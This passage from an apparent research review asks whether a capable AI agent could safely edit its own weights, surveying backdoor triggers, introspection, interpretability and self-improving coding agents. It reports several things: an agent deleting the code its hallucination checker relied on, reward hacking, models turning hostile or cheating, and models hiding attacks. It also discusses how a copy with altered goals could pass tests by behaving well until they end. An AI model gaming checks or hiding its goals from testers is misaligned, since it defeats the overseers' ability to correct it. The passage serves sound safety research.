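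Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the three-digit code that set off the hidden behaviour. It failed on all 100 test cases in each of the five models. They suggest this may be because the task is like reversing a hash function, a calculation that turns text into a number and can't practically be run backwards. Someone can read a program that uses a hash function and see that it will print "yes" for some secret input, without being able to find that input. In the same way, a model might be able to tell that it has acquired a behaviour but not when the behaviour will appear. They describe this explanation as partly speculative.

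Fine-tuning can produce this kind of conditional change by accident or because someone else intended it. For example, a model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code misbehaved only after a trigger phrase. An agent that knew such a behaviour existed would at least know to undo the edit. But if the trigger were as well hidden as the input to a hash function, even a much more capable agent couldn't find it by analysis. Most conditions that gradient descent learns are probably much less opaque, because a network has to learn them gradually from examples, and a network learning a hash function would get no partial credit for being close.

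### Noticing that something has changed

An agent might hope to notice damage from the inside, without special training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could notice when someone had tampered with their internal activity. The procedure had four steps:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record the numbers at one layer.
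2. Subtract the average for other words, which leaves a direction that represents dust.
3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activity, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the dust direction to its activity while it answers, or add nothing.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named the concept correctly. The order mattered because a model that kept mentioning dust might otherwise infer the injection from its own answer. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward saying yes doesn't explain its reports.

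Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 were the most capable models in the study, and stronger models have since replaced both. They did best, but among the other models success didn't closely track general ability, and models without the later training that turns them into assistants did no better than chance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test, in which researchers tell the model that half the trials are controls. Graders score detecting a thought separately from naming it.

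That separation is useful here because an agent could benefit from knowing that something was wrong even if it couldn't say what. Some of Lindsey's other trials are discouraging, though. When the injected direction was random instead of meaningful, Opus 4.1 detected nothing until the injection was about four times as strong as in the main experiment, and then in only 9 trials out of 100. The stray effects of a weight edit probably look more like random directions than like the concept of dust. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no mention of injected thoughts, just 2 answers in 50 suggested that it had noticed the concept, although an agent checking itself after an edit would at least know to be suspicious.

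In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's output as if the model had just said it. When asked, the model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before that point, the model said it had meant to use the word. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier internal state, which is sensible, but the check failed because Lindsey had altered that state too.

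An edit that changed an agent's goals could escape introspection in the same way, because the new behaviour would match the new internal state and the agent would notice nothing wrong. Even a superintelligence with perfect access to its present thoughts would need a record of its old ones to detect the change.

### How much of a network people can read

Researchers have also tried to understand networks from the outside, using tools that a superintelligence could adopt and improve. The most ambitious hope is to read a network's weights the way a programmer reads code. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why a complete list of a network's features wouldn't be enough to do this.

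Layers pass information through a shared list of numbers, in which features overlap because of superposition. If one part of the network writes along a direction that overlaps with the direction a later part reads along, the weights show a connection between them, whether or not that connection is useful. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two features may be strongly connected in the weights but never active at the same time. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of fragments of text.

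Anyone reading the weights therefore has to work out which connections have an effect, which depends on the text the network processes. An edit can also change which connections matter. A connection that has no effect because two features are never active together will start to have one if an edit makes them active together.

Nick Cammarata, of the research company Goodfire, thinks networks are much easier to read than this suggests. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits some famous examples of neurons with several unrelated jobs, such as one in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, but Cammarata argues that the real causes were mostly design faults and weak tools. Researchers found many of these examples in InceptionV1, an image model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy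 to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were. Cammarata also says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, but calls the whole account a working hypothesis.

If that is right, superposition has less to do with individual neurons than many researchers believed. But neurons that each have a clear function could still interfere with one another, because they all write to the same crowded list of numbers. Cammarata's result is compatible with the one from Turner and colleagues, and together they would mean that networks are becoming easy to describe but are still hard to predict.

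A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in language models and then tested whether the descriptions predicted when the neurons would be active. The study found that neurons are mostly sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. But some respond to more than one subject. One responds mainly to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, so an editor who read only the main description would not expect a correction about Denver to affect the model's output about tornadoes.

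testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response posted on LessWrong, highlights one of their figures. Removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. This is good news for anyone who wants a short description of a network. For someone looking for side effects it is less good. If the loss started at 2, an increase of 2.9 percent would raise perplexity by about 6 percent, while *FisherEdit*'s last 800 edits raised it by only 2.6 percent. These are different models, so the comparison is rough, but an agent that described itself only by its strong activations could be leaving out more than the damage it was trying to find. The LessWrong post also points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the technique works on their unpublished designs, though its author expects some of it to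 carry over.

Researchers have also made some progress on prediction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether turning the feature up will steer the model's behavior. This finding also concerns activity rather than weights, but an agent could use the same kind of information to choose where to edit.

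### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand networks completely, by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts work together. In December 2026 the team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it had moved away from this and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text has proved tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

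*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to translate a model's internal numbers into text. The method uses two copies of the model under study. One turns a list of internal numbers h into a short text, and the other turns the text back into a list of numbers ĥ. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to bring ĥ as close to h as possible. The second copy could not reconstruct important information that the text left out.

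Anthropic used the method to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward the texts for being readable or true, yet they became more informative as training continued. Both translators start as copies of the model, so the method uses a network's ability to learn to read activity like its own.

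A translation of this kind, though, describes what the network is doing at one moment, on one input. It doesn't show a self-modifier which weights are responsible or what would happen if they changed. An agent with excellent translations could discover that it had begun to think about deceiving its users, but it would then have to find the cause by other means.

The team's decision does not show that full understanding is impossible for a more capable researcher with more time. A human team set aside a slow project for the time being, partly because its more urgent problems had grown. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning catches less, and several had recently attacked real computer systems or tried to hide what they had done. But the decision does count against the idea that full understanding would arrive naturally as models got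 smarter. The models got much smarter during those years and helped with the research, which still did not produce a complete account.

### When the editor is as complicated as the thing edited

A more general reason for doubt, which doesn't depend on the state of the tools, is that an agent editing its own weights would have to understand something exactly as complicated as itself. Becoming smarter doesn't help if its weights become more complicated at the same rate. Being software doesn't remove this difficulty, though people often assume an AI could improve itself easily because changing software is easier than brain surgery. Moving electrons around on a chip isn't obviously easier than moving molecules around in a brain. Programmers can change software easily mainly because a typical program is far simpler than a programmer's mind and because programming languages present it in terms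 they can follow, and an agent editing its own weights has neither advantage.

An agent could know every detail of its training procedure and still not understand its weights well enough to change one behavior, just as a person can know a great deal about education and genes without knowing how to alter one habit in an adult's brain.

A superintelligence would not need to hold its whole self in mind at once to understand its weights, so being unable to do so would not be decisive. A network with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on an ordinary disk. The agent could write notes, build databases, run statistical programs and divide the work among many copies of itself. Engineers similarly design processors with billions of transistors, though none of them could picture the whole design.

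But the engineers could do that because they built the processor from mostly separate modules. A living cell is a better comparison for a trained network, since nobody designed either to be understood. Biologists have studied cells for generations with excellent tools, yet new drugs still have unpredicted side effects.

A million copies of the agent, each examining one weight per second, would get through a trillion weights in under twelve days. But side effects depend on how weights act together, and a trillion weights form about 5 × 10²³ pairs. At one pair per second each, the copies would need about 16 billion years to examine them all, longer than the universe has existed. Doubling the number of weights would double the time needed to examine individual weights and quadruple the time needed for pairs, and neither estimate includes interactions among three or more weights.

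So the agent would need summaries that let it safely ignore nearly all of those pairs, much as a programming language lets a programmer ignore the electrical state of a chip. Such summaries may not exist for neural networks, and extra intelligence could find them only if they do. The work at Goodfire is some evidence that they exist, because a neuron with one describable function is a good summary of thousands of weights. Interference weights are evidence that the summaries are imperfect and that some of the details they omit still affect the network's behavior. An agent could reduce this problem by making its own network sparser, but sparser networks require more computation.

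### Proving that an edit is safe

An agent worried about its goals might want a proof, rather than just a good prediction, that an edit would leave them unchanged. Some sceptics argue that checking any interesting property of a network must be about as complicated as the network itself, so such a proof would be hopelessly long.

An agent can prove that some edits leave a layer's output unchanged for certain keys, without knowing what the rest of the network does. For example, an editor can add a neuron to correct a single fact. The proof that this neuron outputs zero for every sufficiently different key is one line long, however many weights the rest of the network has. The proof that AlphaEdit leaves a protected key's output unchanged is just as short.

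This even works for goals that the agent can't put into words. If an edit affects only how it plays chess openings, it still has the same values in every other situation. That helps because an agent produced by gradient descent may not have a neat statement of its goals to check against. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one with strange, conflicting drives, for example one that leads it to feed users' delusions and another that leads it to make things up. It would have to use still other drives to settle the conflict. With complete knowledge of its weights, it would know what each drive does, but not which one is the flaw.

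However, the short proofs work because the edits are narrow, and the improvements that matter most to a self-modifier are broad. An agent can't prove that a better way of reasoning leaves its choices unchanged, since the purpose is to change them. It would have to show that the new choices serve its old goals better in situations it hasn't met. To do that, it would need a usable statement of those goals and an account of how the whole network turns them into action. It couldn't test every situation, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of a thousand fragments each.

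A superintelligence would probably learn to design narrow edits that do only what it wants, because people have already made considerable progress in describing how networks work, and predicting how a small change affects a known score takes little compute. The evidence so far gives much less reason to expect that it could make broad changes to how it thinks as precisely. It might find a better way to represent its own reasoning that makes those changes tractable too, but nobody has shown that a trained network allows such a representation.

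## Testing changes on copies without understanding them

An agent that can neither predict nor prove what an edit will do can still try the edit on a copy. Brains don't allow this, because a surgeon can't duplicate a patient, operate on the duplicate and wait to see how it fares. With software the procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the whole system.
2. Change the copy.
3. Test the copy where it can't do any harm.
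4. If the copy does better and shows no damage, put it in the original's place. If not, delete it and try another change.

The agent doesn't need to know what any weight does to test changes on copies of itself. The unedited original also makes the decision in the last step, so it doesn't matter if a copy with altered goals would rather not change back.

### Damage that costs only a copy

Studies of today's models measure how often edits do damage, but an agent that tests copies suffers only the damage its tests miss, which could be far less. A sudden collapse like the one that followed a long series of MEMIT edits would be a disaster for an agent with no backup, but an agent that tested a new copy at every stage would lose only one copy before stopping.

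Side effects would then mostly make self-modification take more time and computing power. If 99 out of 100 candidate edits damaged something, the agent would have to test about a hundred copies for each edit it could use.

The rate of side effects would still affect the risk, because no set of tests catches everything. Suppose a fraction h of the candidate edits are harmful, the tests miss a fraction m of those, and every harmless edit passes. The share of accepted edits that are harmful is then

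hm / (hm + 1 − h)

If half of the candidate edits are harmful and the tests miss one in a thousand of those, about one accepted edit in a thousand is harmful. If 99 percent of the candidates are harmful, about one accepted edit in eleven is harmful with the same tests. An agent with crude editing methods therefore needs much better tests than an agent with good editing methods.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

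Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite was worth making. According to *Goedel Machines*, it would ignore a useful change whose value it couldn't prove. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with experiments because they consider it impossible in practice to prove the benefit of most changes.

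The experiment started with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads records of its past attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

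After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks it tried from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real Python projects, up from 20 percent for the first agent. One useful change let the agent replace a few lines of a file instead of overwriting all of it. Another made it attempt a task several times and had a language model choose the best attempt.

Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent built on the latest working version, the system improved less. A self-modifier may therefore do better if it keeps some lower-scoring copies to build on. Keeping them is safe enough while they stay in storage.

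Researchers have since built several successors. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) lets the agent also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, which the original system kept fixed. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the parent more to compare, such as its own attempts at several tasks, or its attempt and another agent's at the same task. The table includes both systems' results on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

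| System | Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% |

The systems used different language models, so each row shows only how far one system improved on its own starting point.

A fourth system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does AI research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran it for eight days, and it proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. It accepted a rewrite only if the new version scored better on data withheld from the agent being revised. The gains carried over to four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was not a subject of the tasks used for selection.

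Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, in which an agent raises the score it can see without doing the job any better. Their system hadn't selected for or against this side effect. On a separate set of tasks, the rate fell from 55 percent with the first agent to 32 percent with one of the later ones. Selecting on hidden scores may have helped, since tricks that raise only the visible score do little to get an agent selected.

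All four systems change the agent's code, not the language model's weights. Zhang and colleagues mention retraining the model as future work. These results show that copying and testing can improve a complicated program even when nobody foresees what each change will do, but they aren't evidence about the side effects of weight edits.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, did apply the procedure to the weights of a small network that sorts images into 100 categories. In each round, they made three copies, trained each further with a different step size, and picked the one that did best on a set of development images. They then compared it with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a separate set. The first winner beat its parent by 11.9 percentage points and replaced it. The second had led by 0.4 points on the development images, but in the new comparison the copy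 alone was right on 401 draws and the parent alone on 405, so they discarded the copy. A fixed script chose the changes, and the test measured only accuracy on the task, so it would have missed damage to anything else.

### An automated search for side effects

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit designed to look for side effects that a fixed list of questions would miss. The audit gives the same prompts, grouped by topic, to a model before and after a change. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two versions differ. A judge, also a language model, then uses the hypothesis to tell the two versions apart from new, unlabeled answers. The audit keeps the hypotheses that let the judge do better than chance, after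 correcting for the number tested, and another model summarizes them.

To test the audit, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas. The audit identified the persona in every run, although only about 65 percent of the prompt groups revealed it.

They then made ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B. A standard test of the model's attitudes, based on the probability of answering "yes" or "no", showed almost no change, but the audit found many differences. On prompts about people and social groups, about 37 of its 50 hypotheses passed. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and sometimes described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits had involved Tirana, Albania's capital, so that edit had apparently affected unrelated answers. According to the summary, the edited model was also more willing to justify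 harm or deception and endorsed dominance more often.

That last finding is the most relevant to goals, but it needs some caution because the audit statistically tests only the individual hypotheses, not the themes in the summary. The differences were also modest. Given one answer from each version, the judge could typically use a successful hypothesis to tell them apart 63 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

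Pope and colleagues also examined a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, no hypothesis passed. On the prompts about people and social groups, about ten out of 50 passed, and these described vaguer and less accurate answers. An auditor who used only the first set would have found no side effects. They also warn that their method looks at typical answers, so it may miss failures that are rare or that appear only when somebody tries to provoke them.

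### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose an edited copy passes n independent trials without a single failure. If its true chance of failing a trial is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03 percent. At that rate, the system would fail about 3,000 times in ten million uses. It might also never fail, since this upper bound is only the highest failure rate at which the clean record would be unsurprising. To lower the bound to one expected failure in ten million uses, the agent would need 30 million clean trials. That is feasible for short sums, which a computer can generate and check by the million, but not for projects that each take a year.

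The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which the system will work. If they don't, more trials of the same kind won't help. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where an agent gets worse with every change that passes. The agent is tested on ten tasks with a time limit. The first version solves all ten, but too slowly, so it scores 0. The next version solves one task quickly but can no longer solve one of the others. It scores 1, so the agent adopts it, although it solves only nine tasks. After five such changes, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve without a time limit has fallen from ten to five.

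The test can't detect the loss in this example because everything lost took longer than the time limit. No version is trying to cheat. Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit for routine tests and occasionally repeating them with a longer one. This would reveal the damage here, but the agent has to suspect that time is the problem.

### Lost skills and changed goals

Tests usually reveal lost competence. If an edit lowers a copy's accuracy at addition from 99 percent to 90, it will get about ten sums in a hundred wrong instead of one. The agent can check the answers with a calculator, and even a copy with altered goals has good reason to do its best if it wants to replace the original.

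Goal drift is harder to detect because agents with different goals often do the same thing. Suppose the original's goal is to cure diseases, and an edit produces a copy whose goal is to control laboratories. Both will request more laboratories, run them well and report the results honestly, and their behaviour may differ only once nobody can take the laboratories away.

The original can't stage that situation for real, because giving an untrustworthy copy permanent control would cause the disaster the test is meant to prevent. The original controls everything the copy sees, so it could simulate the situation very convincingly. But the copy starts with the original's knowledge, including that the original tests its copies, so a copy that suspects a test can behave well until the test is over.

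Tests can miss a change in a copy's goals even if the copy isn't deceptive. If the new goals affect its choices in only one situation in a million, 10,000 randomly chosen tests have about a 1 percent chance of including such a situation. Fine-tuning has already produced models that misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase.

Some changes in disposition are much easier to find. The models that turned hostile after training on insecure code showed it often enough that a short test would have exposed them. An agent could also look for signs of changed goals in the copy's internal activity. Testing should therefore catch many cases of goal drift, but the cases it misses will tend to be those in which the copy hides its goals or the goals affect its behaviour only in unusual circumstances.

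### Judging a more capable copy

If an edit isn't supposed to change the agent's choices, the original can compare the copy's choices with its own and treat every difference as suspicious. But after an edit that improves planning, the copy should sometimes choose differently. The original then has to work out whether a strange choice reflects better judgement or different goals, and it may not be clever enough to tell.

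In some fields, a tester can check results it could not have produced itself. A weak chess player cannot predict every move of a much stronger one, but can still count the stronger player's wins. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if finding them was very hard. These checks work because the tester can recognize success. A tester has much less evidence for judging a plan whose main effects will appear in fifty years.

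According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the agent would need Vingean reflection, the ability to trust that a future self will use its intelligence to pursue the agent's goals, even though the agent can't predict exactly what that self will do. The term, which refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, comes from a 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares.

An agent could keep each step small, so that every version judges one only slightly more capable than itself. But small errors can still build up over a long series of changes. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, compares this accumulation to mutations in living things. The agent could also keep the first version to check later ones, though the first version would understand less and less of what they did.

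### The Löbian obstacle

Proof seems to offer a way to trust an agent without predicting its actions. Suppose an agent crosses a bridge only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the bridge will hold. It designs a more capable copy that follows the same rule. The agent doesn't know which bridges the copy will cross, but it knows the copy will have a proof that each one will hold. To approve the copy, the agent must prove that, for every bridge, if T proves the bridge will hold, then it will hold.

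Löb's theorem, a result in logic, prevents this. It says that whenever T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", T can also prove P. So if the agent could prove its general claim in T, T would also prove that every bridge will hold, including rotten ones. A reliable T therefore can't prove the claim, and the agent can't approve a copy that reasons exactly as it does. It could approve a copy that used a weaker system, but that copy could only approve one that used an even weaker system.

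Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. *Embedded Agency* describes a different problem, which affects agents that trust their future selves without demanding a reason. These agents put a task off forever because they can always do it later.

The obstacle depends on how the agent reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces it to standard assumptions about knowledge and belief, and offers two logics that avoid it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions reasoning with probabilities as a partial workaround but accepts that the obstacle rules out fully certifying a successor.

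### Statistical confidence in place of proof

An agent that relies on tests doesn't need the general claim about proofs. If the copy has approved 10,000 bridges and all of them have held, the agent can conclude that at most about 0.03 percent of similar bridges will fail. This conclusion comes from the copy's record, so Löb's theorem doesn't block it. But the agent gives up certainty and learns little about bridges unlike those in the record.

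It also has to allow for luck. An agent that tests thousands of useless edits will eventually find some that pass by chance. Wu and colleagues deal with this by setting a limit δ on the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement, and dividing it among the tests. One way is to allow test number k an error probability of

δ / (k(k + 1))

These amounts never add up to more than δ. If δ is 5 percent, the first test gets 2.5 percent, the second about 0.8 percent, and the tenth about 0.05 percent.

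In one simulation, Wu and colleagues let a program adjust its own settings over 40 rounds. When it relied on a quick check, 76.5 percent of the runs included at least one change that didn't help. With the overall error limit and more thorough tests, none of 2,000 runs did, though the program needed about nine times as many comparisons. Thorough tests without the limit worked just as well here, so they account for most of the improvement.

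The later tests are so strict that they reject many real improvements. In another simulation, a small improvement had about a 29 percent chance of passing a test with a 5 percent error probability, but less than a 5 percent chance of passing the tenth test. The guarantee also covers only the average score. A change could raise that average and still introduce a rare failure that destroys the agent or its goals. Wu and colleagues say their method sets no limit on catastrophic losses.

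This method works only if the test keeps measuring what it is meant to measure. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop a model from inventing the results of commands it had never run. The program recorded markers whenever a command really ran, and a hidden checker looked for copies of those markers in the model's text. After only two changes, one agent got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers. The model could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the checking code.

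Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic checker can judge every possible program correctly. They consider a copy that runs the checker on itself, then behaves badly if the checker approves it and well if the checker rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. This is a worst case, and an agent can avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting anything doubtful, though it will then miss some improvements.

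Wu and colleagues protect their test by keeping it outside the part of the system that can change. The agent can then improve its skills and tools, but not the standards and methods it uses to judge a new version. Changing those requires a separate argument, because the old test can't show that a new one is reliable. This could seriously restrict a superintelligence, since the judgement it uses to evaluate its copies may be one of the things it most wants to improve.

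## Training a fresh successor instead of editing

If an agent doubted that its tests would catch every bad edit, it could leave its weights alone, improve its training procedure, and train a new network from scratch. The fragility of its current weights would then matter much less.

### Weights as compiled code

Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that the computer runs. When programmers want to change how a program behaves, they almost always change the source and compile it again instead of editing the machine code.

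Trained weights resemble machine code in this respect. A language model's source code is the code that specifies its architecture, gathers and filters its training data, and runs the training. Other code writes the finished network's instructions and connects it to other software. An AI can read and rewrite all of this. If it wanted a successor with better arithmetic, it could add worked sums to the training text, or change how the network splits long numbers, and train again. It would not need to know which weights did the adding in either network.

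The comparison fails in one important way, because training code specifies only how to score the network. Gradient descent then finds some set of weights that scores well, whereas a correct compiler preserves the behavior that source code specifies. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples that never mentioned AI enslaving people, yet the resulting model sometimes praised the idea.

Some people doubt that better training code would help an agent much, because models improve slowly as developers spend more computation on them. If the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, then a training method ten times as efficient has the same effect as ten times the computation and lowers that part of the loss by only about 11 percent. The usual reply is that much bigger gains must be possible, since a child learns to talk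 from something like a hundred million words, while OLMo-1B trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But a system that learns from as little data as a child may not be a network of the present kind, in which case evidence about editing present networks might not apply to it at all.

### Improving without changing any weights

An agent that is bad at long division can use a calculator. This changes no weights, and the agent can stop using the calculator if something goes wrong. An agent can also look up new facts in notes, and SCR used this approach to give a model new facts more reliably than AlphaEdit did. The Darwin Gödel Machine also improved a great deal by rewriting the tools around a language model whose weights stayed fixed.

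Faster hardware is safer still. If a new chip does the same arithmetic ten times as fast, the network gives the same answers in a tenth of the time, and the agent can spend the rest on longer reasoning or on running more copies. (Engineers also speed models up by storing each weight with fewer digits. That alters nearly every weight slightly, so it can have side effects.)

These methods have limits. The network still has to decide when to use the calculator and what to do with the result, and a model won't look up a theorem if it doesn't recognise that the problem calls for it. Notes can also cause goal drift. An agent might write on Monday that its users seem untrustworthy, read this on Tuesday as an established fact, and gradually come to work against them, even though its weights haven't changed. Unlike a damaged weight, the note is in words, so the agent can find, question and delete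 it.

A superintelligence might extend its abilities a lot with tools and hardware, since it would start out more capable than any person. But it would need different weights to grasp ideas its present network can't represent.

### How AI helps to build the next model

At the leading AI companies, self-improvement already means helping to build the next model. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to those companies' research. According to the report, some observers expect full automation to follow, while others see only a mundane extension of existing software tools.

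METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since tried to measure the effect. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at the company saw "signs of life".

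Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Readers also can't check the central judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind the conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

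The share due to AI is more doubtful than the acceleration itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress in software is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 percent. Tadepalli argues that a company whose AI makes its researchers more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power, and that counting this growth in computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. One could answer that AI also deserves some credit for the extra computing power if the company bought it because AI made it worthwhile.

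By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research, although AI was automating some parts with humans still involved. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

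Google's two statements can both be true if AI helped with many parts of the work but something else limited overall progress, or if AI's help grew between October and November. The October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it is a formal safety assessment. METR and Google also studied different companies, and AI may have helped one more than the other.

At both companies, AI contributes to research and training, but no model improves by rewriting its own weights with methods like ROME. This is good evidence that AI can help produce better AI without understanding or editing weights. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would choose, since people decide how to use today's models and favour training partly because they are bad at editing. Developers also often build several releases by continuing to train the same pretrained network, so a new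 model is not always a fresh start and can keep old faults.

### What a fresh start avoids and what it costs

A network trained from random weights has no history of edits. If correcting a fact about Albania made the agent's old network lose some knowledge of chemistry, the new one avoids that loss because the correction is in its training text from the start. The agent can also leave out obsolete material and choose a wider or weight-sparse network, which should be easier to change later.

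A training run takes far more computation than an edit. By a common estimate, training a network with N weights on D fragments of text takes 6ND operations, or about 7 × 10²³ for 8 billion weights and 15 trillion fragments. An edit that processed 10,000 fragments by the same procedure would take about 5 × 10¹⁴, so the agent could make around 1.5 billion edits with the computation needed to train one successor. This comparison overstates the advantage of editing, since a single training run can include thousands of improvements and the edits would have ruined the network long before the billionth. Still, training a successor would be a very computation-heavy way for an agent to correct one habit.

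A self-modifier that trained a fresh successor also couldn't be sure what it would get. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary test questions. The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

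BERT was small by present standards, and larger models handle such sentences easily. But the experiment shows that models from different training runs can answer a question differently when neither the examples nor the usual tests settle it. If an agent trained 100 successors, they could likewise differ on a question about goals, such as whether to keep a promise when nobody would ever find out. The agent could choose the best of the 100 if it thought to ask them that question.

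A successor starts from random weights and has to acquire the agent's goals, whereas an edit starts from a network that already has them. The agent might write its goals down and reward the successor for following them, but an agent produced by gradient descent may be unable to state all of its goals. If the agent instead rewards whatever it approves of, the successor may learn to win approval, much as the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained learned to cheat on programming tasks. The agent could also train the successor to imitate it.

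The agent would have some advantages over human developers. It would itself be a working example of the goals it wanted to instil, and it could query itself millions of times. Human developers have no network that already has exactly the goals they want to instil. Two networks trained in similar ways may also resemble each other more than either resembles a person, so the agent could predict better than a human how its successor will interpret a training example. However, this resemblance helps less the more the agent improves the design.

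### What passes from one network to another

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Two sets of experiments from 2025 suggest that the student's starting weights affect how much it inherits from the teacher beyond the behaviour it is trained to copy.

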